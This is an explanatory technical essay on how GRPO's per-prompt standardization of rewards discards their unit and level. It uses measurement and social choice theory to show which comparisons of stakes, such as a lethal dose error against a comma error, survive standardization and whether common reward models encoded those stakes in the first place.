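# What reward information survives per-prompt standardization in policy optimization

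## What is per-prompt standardization?

Per-prompt standardization is a way of rescaling scores when training a language model by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the training program makes the high-scoring answers more likely. To standardize the scores, the program samples several answers to the same question, subtracts their average score from each score, and divides by the standard deviation of the scores. Each result is the number of standard deviations by which an answer scored above or below the average. The best-known method with this step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Wolfe's *GRPO++* describes as the optimizer behind most open-source reasoning models.

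Subtracting the mean reward removes information about how good the answers were in absolute terms, and dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how far apart their rewards were. Many papers nevertheless treat standardization as a routine step.

### From a prompt to a gradient

A prompt is the text that a model receives, such as a maths problem or a request for medical advice. The policy is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The policy gives response y to prompt x the probability π(y | x), which depends on the model's parameters θ, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it.

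A grader then gives the response a number, the reward r(x, y). For maths, the grader can be a short program that returns 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. For open-ended requests, it is often a reward model, a second neural network trained on comparisons between responses to predict which ones people prefer.

Training tries to raise the average reward. A single formula, the policy gradient, gives the direction in which to change the parameters:

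∇J(θ) = E[ (r(x, y) − b(x)) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here J(θ) is the policy's average reward over all prompts and its own responses to them. The gradient, ∇, is the direction in which a small change to θ raises a quantity fastest. E is an average over prompts from the training set and responses sampled from the policy. ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that makes the response y to prompt x more likely. The baseline b(x) is a number that may depend on the prompt but not on the response.

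Training samples responses and raises or lowers each one's probability according to how far its reward is above or below the baseline, which increases J on average. A response's advantage is the number that multiplies its gradient. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

The baseline b(x) does not change the expected gradient, because the probabilities of all responses to a prompt add up to 1 and subtracting the same amount from every reward has no effect on average. A good baseline does reduce the noise in the gradient estimate. If every reward for a prompt lies between 90 and 100, then without a baseline each update strongly raises the probability of the sampled response, and only the small differences between these updates distinguish better responses from worse ones. With a baseline of 95, updates raise the probability of responses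 that score above 95 and lower the probability of those that score below it.

### The GRPO advantage

Before GRPO, the usual choice was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which gets its baseline from a value network, an additional neural network that learns to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang, Zhu et al., 2024) introduced GRPO largely to remove that network. The value network is typically about as big as the policy, so it uses a lot of memory and computation. It is also awkward to train, because it must predict the reward at every token (a word or piece of a word) while the reward model usually scores only the last one.

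Their replacement is simple. For each question the program samples a group of G responses (64 in their experiments) and uses the group's own mean reward as the baseline. It then divides by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / (spread + ε)

A_i is the advantage of the i-th response and r_i is its reward. The mean is taken over the G rewards, and the spread is their standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Dividing by G − 1 instead of G in that average would shrink every advantage by the same factor if all groups have the same size. *DeepSeekMath* omits the small constant ε from its formula; later implementations add it to avoid dividing by zero. Every token of a response gets the same advantage.

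This method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. The gain came from the whole procedure, so it isn't evidence that the division in particular helped.

Suppose four responses to one prompt earn rewards of 2, 4, 4 and 10. The mean is 5, so the differences from it are −3, −1, −1 and +5. Their squares are 9, 1, 1 and 25, which average 9, so the standard deviation is 3. Ignoring ε, we divide each difference by 3 to get advantages of −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67.

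Now suppose someone rewrites the grader so that every reward is 1,000 times as large. Or suppose they subtract 50 from each original reward, so that even the best response scores −40.

| Rewards | Mean | Spread | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 4, 10 | 5 | 3 | −1, −0.33, −0.33, +1.67 |
| 2,000, 4,000, 4,000, 10,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 | −1, −0.33, −0.33, +1.67 |
| −48, −46, −46, −40 | −45 | 3 | −1, −0.33, −0.33, +1.67 |

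The advantages are the same in all three rows, so training reinforces the fourth response equally whether it scores −40 or 10,000. Multiplying the rewards by a positive number multiplies both their distances from the mean and their spread by that number, so the ratio stays the same. Adding a constant moves the mean along with the rewards, so the distances don't change. These changes can also differ from prompt to prompt. If the rewards for a single prompt were multiplied by 1,000 and all others were left alone, the policy would still learn the same thing.

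Many training runs include a KL penalty, a term with weight beta that discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model, usually the model from before training. PPO typically subtracts this penalty from the reward. In GRPO, *DeepSeekMath* instead makes it a separate term in the training objective, so the advantage depends only on the grader's scores.

The constant ε makes the standardization slightly inexact. *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026) sets it to one millionth, which is also the default in the *grpo_advantage module* of ModelScope's Trinity training library. With a spread of 3, this changes the advantages by about one part in three million. But dividing the four rewards above by a million gives 0.000002, 0.000004, 0.000004 and 0.000010. Their spread is 0.000003 and the divisor is 0.000004, so the advantages shrink to three quarters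 of their former size, becoming −0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and +1.25. Dividing the rewards by another thousand brings the advantages close to zero. In general, ε multiplies every advantage by spread / (spread + ε), so the unit of the reward matters again once the spread is close to ε or below it.

This should rarely happen. With a right-or-wrong grader and eight responses, the spread is either zero or at least 0.33. Reward model scores can be closer together, but on an ordinary scale they would have to agree to about five decimal places before ε had much effect. If all the rewards in a group are equal, ε makes the result zero rather than zero divided by zero, and the group has no effect on the policy.

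### Why divide at all, and what else to divide by

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reason for the division, which is that it makes advantages comparable across prompts whose rewards cover different ranges. The practical worry is that very large advantages make an update too aggressive and very small ones make it vanish, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The same textbook calls normalization a trick. Subtracting a baseline preserves the expected gradient, but dividing changes its direction.

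Dividing one group's advantages by a positive number changes the size of that group's contribution to the update but not its direction. A training step adds up the contributions from many prompts, so giving each prompt its own divisor changes the direction of the sum.

Researchers have proposed several alternatives, and three of them matter here.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu and colleagues subtract the mean reward but don't divide by the standard deviation, so A_i = r_i − mean. Their method, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), also makes a separate change: it stops dividing each response's loss by its length. They object that GRPO computes the standard deviation for each question, which weights questions differently, whereas reinforcement learning has normally computed it over a whole batch (all the responses in a training step). They call this the question-level difficulty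 bias because the questions that gain weight are those the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that including the response being evaluated in the group mean is harmless, despite the rule that a baseline can't depend on the response. A response's distance from the group mean is always (G − 1)/G times its distance from the average of the other responses. In the group above, the reward of 10 is 6.67 above the average of the other three, 3.33, and three quarters of 6.67 is 5. The factor is the same for every response, so the learning rate (the overall step size) absorbs it.

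**Division by a batch-wide standard deviation.** The program still subtracts each group's own mean, but divides the results by one standard deviation taken over the batch. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists this as two-step normalization. *REINFORCE++* (2025) argues that in a large batch (e.g. 1,024 responses), the batch statistics become nearly constant, so the bias from dividing by them fades.

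**Division by a fixed constant** uses a divisor that is chosen before training and never changes. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) multiplies the centered rewards by 6, which is the same as dividing by one sixth. This is mathematically equivalent to centering alone with a different learning rate.

The same paper has an example that separates the options well. One group of three responses earns 0, 0.5 and 1, and another earns 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The gap between best and worst is ten times as large in the first group. If these two groups made up an entire batch, the advantages would be:

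| Method | Rewards 0, 0.5, 1 | Rewards 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Per-prompt standardization | −1.22, 0, +1.22 | −1.22, 0, +1.22 |
| Centering only | −0.5, 0, +0.5 | −0.05, 0, +0.05 |
| Batch-wide spread | −1.72, 0, +1.72 | −0.17, 0, +0.17 |
| Fixed factor of 6 | −3, 0, +3 | −0.3, 0, +0.3 |

Only per-prompt standardization removes the factor of ten. The other methods differ in the overall size of the update but keep the ratio between the two groups.

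### Who still divides

Per-prompt standardization is still common in the open libraries that most people start from, and it is often the default. In mid-2026, Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for its TRL library, listed defaults of "group" for `scale_rewards` and eight responses per prompt. Users can change `scale_rewards` to "batch" or "none". The documentation mentions the difficulty bias, but also warns that without the division, the size of each update depends directly on the raw scale of the rewards. verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* page tells users who want Dr. GRPO to switch the standard deviation off. In rLLM, GRPO means centering within the group, and the division is optional. AReaL lets users choose separately where the mean and the standard deviation come from (group, batch or neither). Its Dr. GRPO preset takes the mean from the group and uses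 no standard deviation, according to inclusionAI's *Group Relative Policy Optimization Done Right (Dr.GRPO)*.

Published training recipes vary more in whether they divide by the group's standard deviation. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains models to solve maths problems with tools, keeps the division, as does DAPO, a popular successor to GRPO that Yu and colleagues published in 2025. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) follows the DAPO recipe of filtering out groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, then dividing by the standard deviation of each remaining group. The 2026 paper on draft models mentioned above also divides, then caps extreme advantages, but its groups are windows of text cut from one sequence rather than whole responses to a prompt.

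Others have stopped dividing by the group's spread. For *Magistral* (2025), the French AI company Mistral compared dividing by the group's spread, dividing by the spread of a minibatch (a slice of the batch), and not normalizing. It found no significant difference in performance or in how response length grew, and chose the minibatch version, citing the difficulty bias. But in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), which tested two Qwen3 base models, dividing by a batch-wide spread gave clearly better accuracy than dividing by a per-group one. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications*, rewards rose faster and peaked higher without the per-group division. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) leaves the division out and describes this as following recent practice, and the practitioners' guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) teaches removing it as a fix.

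DeepSeek, the Chinese lab where GRPO began, used it to train the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). By December of that year, in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the lab still used the name GRPO but defined the advantage as the reward minus the group mean, without dividing by the group's standard deviation. So you can no longer tell from the name which formula a team used. DeepSeek writes in the model card for its 2026 V4 series that it trained specialist models by "RL with GRPO", which could mean either formula.

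The division is optional, but a newcomer who accepts the defaults will often apply it without noticing. Suppose one group contains four answers to a question about commas, and another contains four answers to a question about drug doses, where the worst answer could kill someone. If the rewards in both groups form the same pattern around their mean, training uses −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67 both times, however low the grader scored the lethal answer. This raises the question of which facts about a reward can no longer affect the policy.

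## Which facts about a reward survive it?

Standardization gives the rewards 2, 4, 4 and 10 the same advantages as 2,000, 4,000, 4,000 and 10,000. This is harmless if the thousandfold difference is only a change of unit, such as from kilograms to grams, but it loses real information if a thousand times as much was at stake. Measurement theory, the study of which conclusions a set of numbers supports, has tools for telling these cases apart. AI evaluation seldom uses them, which Perrier (2025) criticizes in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*.

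### Scale types and meaningful statements

In 1946 the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens classified measurement scales by which changes to the numbers they allow. *Aggregation functions for decision making* (Marichal, 2009) gives examples of the three types that matter here. On an ordinal scale, only the order matters. Some cities grade their air from 1 (unhealthy) to 5 (excellent), but they could equally use 1, 7, 8, 15 and 23. On an interval scale, the unit and the zero point are both conventions, so one may multiply every number by the same positive constant and then add the same constant to each. For example, multiplying degrees Celsius by 9/5 and adding 32 gives degrees Fahrenheit. A ratio scale, such as mass, has a true zero, so one may change only the unit.

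A statement is meaningful if no permitted change of the numbers changes whether it is true. "20°C is twice as hot as 10°C" fails this test, because in Fahrenheit the temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees. "The rise from 10°C to 20°C is twice the rise from 20°C to 25°C" passes, because in Fahrenheit the rises are 18 and 9 degrees.

Stevens's typology has critics, partly because percentages don't fit any of its types and statisticians have never generally accepted his rule against averaging ordinal data. These objections matter less here than in psychology, because we don't need to settle what type of scale a reward really has. Standardization is a known formula, so we can work out which changes to the rewards don't affect its output, and then which statements about the rewards stay true under all those changes.

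### One rescaling for all prompts, or one for each

A positive affine transformation replaces every reward r with ar + b, where a is greater than zero. This changes only the reward's unit and zero point. *ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that GRPO's advantages stay the same even if every group gets its own a and b. If the program divides by one number for the whole batch instead of one per group, a must be the same for every prompt. *SetGRPO* (2026) tested the invariance by applying four positive affine transformations to frozen groups of responses, and found no systematic change in the training coefficients.

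Utility has no natural unit or zero. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences among gambles meet certain consistency conditions, one can give each outcome a number such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. To find these numbers, give the worst outcome 0 and the best outcome 1. If the person is indifferent between some other outcome and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, that outcome gets 0.7. Choosing different numbers for the worst and best outcomes changes each utility r to ar + b, with the same a and b for every outcome. Per-prompt standardization also rescales and shifts rewards, but its a and b can differ between prompts, so the freedom to choose a unit and zero for utility doesn't show that standardization loses nothing.

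Standardization allows a separate transformation for each prompt, whereas the theorem allows only one for the whole function. Each transformation has a shift and a scale, so 1,000 prompts give 2,000 free parameters instead of 2.

Suppose half of all prompts are about commas and half are about drug doses. A right answer earns 1, a wrong comma earns 0, and a wrong dose earns −99. Policy A gets every comma right but gets one dose in a hundred wrong. Policy B gets half the commas wrong but every dose right. Policy A averages 1 on commas and 0 on doses, or 0.5 overall. Policy B averages 0.5 on commas and 1 on doses, or 0.75 overall, so B is better.

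If we add 99 to the dose rewards and divide the result by 100, a wrong dose earns 0 and a right one still earns 1. Policy B still averages 0.75, but policy A now averages 0.995 and ranks higher. Rescaling the rewards in the same way for both kinds of prompt could not reverse the ranking. GRPO doesn't perform this exact rescaling, because its divisor depends on which responses the policy samples. But its advantages are identical under both sets of rewards, so we can't tell from them that policy B was better under the original rewards.

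### Prompts in the place of persons

Economists know this problem from trying to add up the well-being of different people. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow looked for a rule that combines people's rankings of some alternatives into one social ranking. He wanted the rule to work for any set of individual rankings, respect unanimous preferences, have no dictator, and rank any two alternatives using only how people rank those two. He proved that no such rule exists when there are three or more alternatives.

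In 1970, Amartya Sen argued that Arrow's rule uses too little information. Sen gave each person a numerical utility function and asked which changes to these functions lose no information. Those changes determine which comparisons between people are possible. The same scheme applies to training if prompts replace people and a complete set of answers, one to each prompt, replaces a social alternative. The reward for an answer then corresponds to a person's utility.

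Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, list the classes along with the rules for combining utilities that remain open under each, given conditions close to Arrow's and equal treatment of persons. Applied to prompts, their list looks like this:

| Comparability class | Changes that lose nothing | Form of the reward | Ways to combine prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
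| Full comparability | One a and one b for all prompts | Raw | Sum, minimum or maximum |
| Unit comparability | One a for all prompts, a separate b for each | Centered | Sum |
| Cardinal non-comparability | A separate a and b for each prompt | Standardized | None |
| Ordinal non-comparability | A separate increasing function for each prompt | Ranks within the group | None |

The training objective is the average reward over prompts, and comparing policies by that average requires only that rewards on different prompts share a unit. Adding 50 to every reward on one prompt raises every policy's average by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Centering keeps the shared unit because it only subtracts each prompt's mean, but standardizing loses it by also dividing by each prompt's standard deviation.

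Raw rewards have a limit too. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, points out that adding the same constant to everybody's utility changes no comparison of levels or differences. Fully comparable utilities therefore can't show whether a society is destitute or fabulously rich without an independent norm that fixes the zero point. Likewise, raw rewards can show that a response to one prompt is worse than a response to another, but not that it is harmful, unless a known score separates harmless responses from harmful ones.

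### Why cardinal numbers alone don't help

Standardized rewards contain more information than ranks, but under Arrow's conditions they are no better for combining prompts. Sen showed this in 1970, and Blackorby and Bossert (2004) give a short proof in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*.

Suppose one person's utilities for two alternatives are 3 and 5. Under Arrow's independence condition, a rule for ranking the two alternatives can use only these two numbers from this person. A positive affine transformation can turn them into any other pair in the same order, because a straight line runs through any two points. For example, multiplying by 248.5 and subtracting 742.5 turns 3 and 5 into 3 and 500. If a rule ignores such transformations, and each person may have a different one, the rule can respond only to the direction of each person's gain and not to its size, so Arrow's impossibility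 returns.

The impossibility itself does not carry over to GRPO, because GRPO breaks the independence condition. Roberts explains that cardinal information about one person starts to matter only when there is a third alternative to compare with, and a group usually has third responses. In the group with rewards 2, 4, 4 and 10, the advantages of a response scoring 2 and one scoring 4 are 0.67 apart. If the last response had scored 2 instead of 10, the spread would have been 1 instead of 3, and the same two responses would have had advantages 2 apart. With centering alone, the difference is 2 in both groups. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) uses this kind of dependence on the other responses to prove that GRPO is not equivalent to Direct Preference Optimization, a popular method that trains on pairs of responses.

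So GRPO does combine prompts without making any one of them a dictator. It does this by using the spread of each group's rewards as that group's unit, which some theorists defend as the fair choice when no common unit exists. Sen's argument still applies in a narrower sense, because we cannot tell from the standardized rewards whether that choice of unit was right.

Philosophers disagree about whether one person's pain and another's have a common measure. Rewards for different prompts may well share a unit, because a single grader often scores every prompt. If they do, per-prompt standardization discards a comparison that was available. Roberts draws a similar distinction for people, between comparisons that are meaningless and comparisons that are meaningful but unavailable.

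In *Ethics without numbers*, Nebel (2023) objects to the whole approach on grounds that apply fully here. If everyone's utilities double, people may be twice as well off, or someone may have halved the unit of measurement. The numbers are the same either way, so a rule that ignores changes of unit also ignores real changes. If dose errors became ten times as deadly and the grader multiplied its dose rewards by ten, GRPO's advantages would not change. This invariance comes from the formula and is not evidence that comparisons of reward size are meaningless. A developer can use GRPO without believing that they are.

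### What is left of a group

Much more survives within a single group. Unless the rewards in a group are all equal, standardized rewards have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1. These two constraints on the G rewards leave G − 2 degrees of freedom.

Standardization removes only a reward's unit and zero, so groups that differ in any other way get different advantages. Let one group have rewards r with mean m and spread s, and another have rewards r′ with mean m′ and spread s′. If their standardized rewards are equal, then (r − m)/s = (r′ − m′)/s′ for every response. Solving for r′ gives r′ = (s′/s)r + (m′ − ms′/s), a positive affine transformation of r, which changes only the unit and zero.

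Standardization removes only two degrees of freedom from a group's rewards, leaving six with eight responses and 62 with the 64 used in *DeepSeekMath*. But those two are the level and the spread, which are needed to compare the group with any other.

Standardization preserves the ratios between the differences in a group's rewards. If the rewards are 2, 4, 4 and 10, the gap between the best response and the middle ones is three times the gap between the middle ones and the worst, and the same is true of their advantages. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) relies on this. Its method applies a nonlinear function to the rewards before GRPO standardizes them, and the function's effect on these ratios survives because standardization removes only affine changes.

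Under GRPO, a failure penalty of zero and a negative one give identical gradients when rewards take only two values, but not when some responses earn partial credit. *Shop-R1* (2025), which trains models to imitate online shoppers, states this slightly too broadly, arguing that the gradients are identical as long as the order of the responses stays the same. Rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 give advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. Lowering the failure reward to −1 keeps the order but changes the advantages to −1.37, +0.39 and +0.98, so training now encourages the half-right response, whose advantage was previously zero.

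The weights between different goals also survive if the program adds up the rewards before standardizing. Suppose one response scores 3 for style and 0 for safety, and another scores 1 for each. The first wins 3 to 2. If the developer multiplies safety scores by five, the second wins 6 to 3. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that such reversals are possible and treats them as a defect. Its own method standardizes each reward separately and then adds the results, so multiplying the safety scores by five would change nothing, even if the developer did it on purpose to give safety more weight.

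With groups of two, G − 2 is zero, and only the order of the rewards is left. The mean lies halfway between the two rewards and the standard deviation is half the gap, so the better response gets +1 and the worse one gets −1. Rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 have the same effect as rewards of 1 and −1,000. Averaging over many groups doesn't recover how far apart the rewards were. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that the long-run effect depends on how often a response beats another sample from the policy. As groups get larger, it comes to depend instead on the response's distance from the policy's mean reward, in standard deviations.

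When rewards are 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, standardization preserves how rare each outcome is within its group. If k of G responses succeed, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, as Bay and Yearick note, or √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate k/G. A success lies 1 − p above the mean, so its advantage is √((1 − p)/p), and a failure gets −√(p/(1 − p)). In a group of eight, a success gets +2.65 if it is the only one, +1 if it is one of four, and +0.38 if it is one of seven.

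If a grader returns only 0 or 1, an advantage of 2.65 implies a success rate of one in eight. Standardization therefore hides very little about such a group unless all its rewards are equal. A group of eight right answers and a group of eight wrong ones both get eight advantages of zero.

But any two-valued group gives these same numbers, whatever the two values are. Lin and colleagues consider twelve correct responses, one of which receives a small penalty for an unnecessary zoom into a photograph. Its advantage is −3.32, the lowest possible in a group of twelve, no matter how small the penalty. A wrong answer in an evenly split group gets only −1. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a similar effect in agents trained with a small extra reward for prediction at each step. When every attempt at the task failed, standardization cancelled the coefficient that kept this reward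 small, and the resulting advantages reached 5 to 9 in size.

### Statements kept and lost

In the table below, "kept" means a reader can still tell from the numbers whether the statement is true, assuming the grader scored accurately and in the same unit on every prompt. Dividing by a batch-wide spread or a fixed constant gives the same entries as centering.

| Statement | Raw | Centered | Standardized | Ranks |
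|---|---|---|---|---|
| This response is better than that one to the same prompt. | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| One response beat the other seven, which tied. | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| The best response leads the second by three times as much as the second leads the third. | Kept | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| This error is ten times worse than that one on another prompt, each measured against a right answer in its own group. | Kept | Kept | Lost | Lost |
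| Avoiding this dose error is worth making two comma errors. | Kept | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| Responses to this prompt are better on average than responses to that one. | Kept | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| All eight responses are right, rather than all wrong. | Kept if a known score marks a right answer | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| This response is harmful in absolute terms. | Kept if a known score marks harm | Lost | Lost | Lost |

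## Did the reward contain the stakes in the first place?

Dividing rewards by their standard deviation can remove information about stakes only if the rewards contained it, and many common rewards do not. If a grader gives the same penalty for a lethal dose error and a missing comma, no choice of divisor can recover the difference in severity.

### Reward models fitted to choices

In the comparisons that most reward models learn from, an annotator sees two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. The usual assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, is that a response's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

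P(y beats y′ | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, its chance is 95%.

Training fits rewards that make the annotators' picks most probable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this can identify only differences in reward, because adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the amount can differ from prompt to prompt. We could add 50 to the reward of every answer about commas and nothing to the answers about drug doses, and the rewards would fit the data equally well. A trained network still outputs some reward level for each prompt, but that level comes from how the network generalizes, not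 from the annotators' picks. Centering rewards within each prompt therefore removes no information that came from the comparisons.

The unit of the reward is harder to interpret. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) assumes that annotators have a utility for each response, add random noise to it, and pick the response with the larger total. The chance that they choose one response over another then depends on the difference in utility divided by the scale of the noise, which the paper sets to 1 for simplicity. So a reward difference measures how consistently people choose one response over the other, not how much the choice matters.

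Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare two pairs of responses in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. In one pair, the responses are identical except that one has an obvious spelling error. In the other, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Annotators would pick the better response nearly 100% of the time in both pairs, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large. Real datasets are even less informative because they typically contain only one comparison per pair, which isn't enough to measure how often each response would win.

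Disagreement between annotators makes the reward an even poorer measure of the stakes. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example with two options, one of which is worth 0 to everyone. Suppose the other is worth 1 to 70% of people and −100 to the remaining 30%, for an average of −29.3. The majority picks it 73% of the time and the minority almost never does, so it wins 51% of all comparisons and gets the higher reward. Fitting one reward to everyone's comparisons gives too little weight to the people who care most, because their choices are the least noisy.

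*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes how, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the fitted rewards generally rank responses by how often they beat a randomly drawn alternative. This favours widely acceptable responses over strongly supported ones. Many developers also reduce the annotators' votes on each pair to the majority's choice before fitting, which throws away the choice frequencies too.

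### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum prove that if an algorithm sees only which response won each comparison, no number of comparisons can guarantee that it will pick the developer's most preferred model from every possible set of candidates.

The proof needs only two models and two prompts, where each model is better on a different prompt. Suppose two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparison data would be identical, so the algorithm must choose the same model for both developers, and that choice will be wrong for one of them. In the paper's illustration, counting wins selects a model that makes small improvements, worth 0.2 each, on two of three prompts over a model whose fix for a critical medical error is worth 100.

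Trade-offs like this occur in training. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples through a run of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), and 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with, even though the average loss fell.

They also prove that two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if one equals the other multiplied by a positive number shared by all prompts, plus an amount that may differ for each prompt. This condition is the unit comparability described in the previous section. It allows centering the rewards for each prompt, but not dividing them by a different number for each prompt.

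To fix this, they ask annotators for the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. They then train the reward model so that the difference between the two responses' rewards matches that amount. They collected over 25,000 such judgments from five annotators, using conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. The annotators said that naming an amount made each example take roughly 6–10% longer.

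The judgments contain information that the choices lack. On held-out examples, a model trained on the payments predicted them with 55.92% lower squared error than a model trained only on which response won. That comparison favours the first model, since it was trained on the quantity it had to predict.

A more direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeler to say which model they preferred overall. Cardinal DPO, a variant trained on payments, put more weight on the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, cardinal DPO did so 91.7% of the time and ordinary DPO 33.3%. So ordinary comparisons often lead to the right model, but they do badly when knowing the stakes changes the answer.

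In a simulation where another reward model supplied the true values, cardinal DPO reached a 50% higher average reward. Its labels there were exact differences in reward, with none of the noise of human judgments. The last experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the real payments:

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs ranked correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
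| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As the theory predicts, no more pairs are correct overall, but more of the important ones are. I would not rely on the sizes of these differences, though.

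The paper gives no error bars for these scores, several are close to chance, and they depend heavily on beta, the weight of the KL penalty. Lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.01 raised cardinal DPO's score on the first measure from 51.6% to 65.0%, and raising it to 0.25 lowered both methods' scores to 34.0%.

Willingness to pay is also an imperfect measure of stakes. The labelers never spent money, although Whitfill and Slocum cite evidence that stated and real payments are usually not far apart. The theory assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same however much someone has already spent. In a small check, labelers agreed only about 67% of the time. And a labeler who doesn't notice that a dose is wrong will offer nothing to correct it. The paper's example of a high payment, 6.34, is for replacing a spreadsheet error message with an answer, which improves the response a lot but doesn't affect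 safety.

To put labelers on a common scale, each labeler's payments are divided by that labeler's standard deviation. This is like per-prompt standardization with labelers in place of prompts, and it assumes that all labelers care equally strongly on average. It removes much less information, because each labeler judged many prompts and the relative stakes of those prompts survive.

GRPO would undo the work of collecting these judgments, because dividing by each group's spread removes their shared unit.

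### Checkers, rubrics and model graders

A right-or-wrong checker gives every correct answer one point, whether the program under test sorts a list or controls an insulin pump. The average reward is therefore the share of correct answers, and it contains no information about stakes.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Every Question Has Its Own Value*, object to training on correctness alone. They include human judgments of each question's value in the reward, using exam-style data that gives a value for every question, and report better results. But simply multiplying the reward by the question's value would not work with per-prompt standardization, which cancels any such factor.

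Rubrics look more promising, because they give different weights to different faults. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a checklist of 7 to 20 items for each medical or scientific question. Essential items have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. The reward is the total weight of the items the response satisfies, divided by the total weight of the checklist.

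That last division gives every prompt the same maximum reward of 1 before GRPO standardizes anything. It also makes the penalty for a mistake depend on the length of the checklist. If one prompt's weights add up to 5 and another's to 10, missing an essential item lowers the reward by 0.2 on the first and 0.1 on the second. The weights encode which faults matter most within a prompt, which standardization preserves, but not which prompts matter most.

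Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing the whole checklist to a model grader, which rated each response from 1 to 10. The grader rates responses to one prompt at a time, so nothing makes its scores comparable across prompts. It could give a 2 to a clumsy sentence on one prompt and to a dangerous prescription on another. The lowest possible score is also 1, so if the worst comma error already gets a 1, a response that recommends a fatal dose can't score lower.

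Some scoring rules discard severity more obviously. HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, gives each criterion between −10 and +10 points. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, the score is the sum of the points divided by the maximum possible, and negative scores are raised to zero. A response that earns 8 points but makes one harmful suggestion worth −10 totals −2. Another that earns nothing and makes three such suggestions totals −30. Both score 0. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on summarizing clinical evidence, uses the same floor. These are benchmarks, but a training reward with this floor would lose the same information.

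### Rewards that grade harm

OpenAI built a reward for GPT-5 that takes the severity of a violation into account. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes it as the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, both between 0 and 1. A response gets a safety score of 1 if it fully complies with the safety policy, something in between for a borderline or minor violation, and 0 for a severe or definitive one.

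For example, two groups of four responses might each include three that earn 0.9. The fourth response in the first group contains a minor violation and earns 0.6, while the fourth in the second group contains a severe violation and earns 0. Centering alone gives the severe violation an advantage of −0.675, three times the minor violation's −0.225, but standardization gives both −1.73. If both violations occur in the same group, the severe one still gets the lower advantage.

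The reward can't distinguish between harms once they reach its floor of 0. All severe violations score 0, whether they could hurt one person or thousands. A safe refusal with no helpfulness scores 0, the same as detailed instructions for a weapon.

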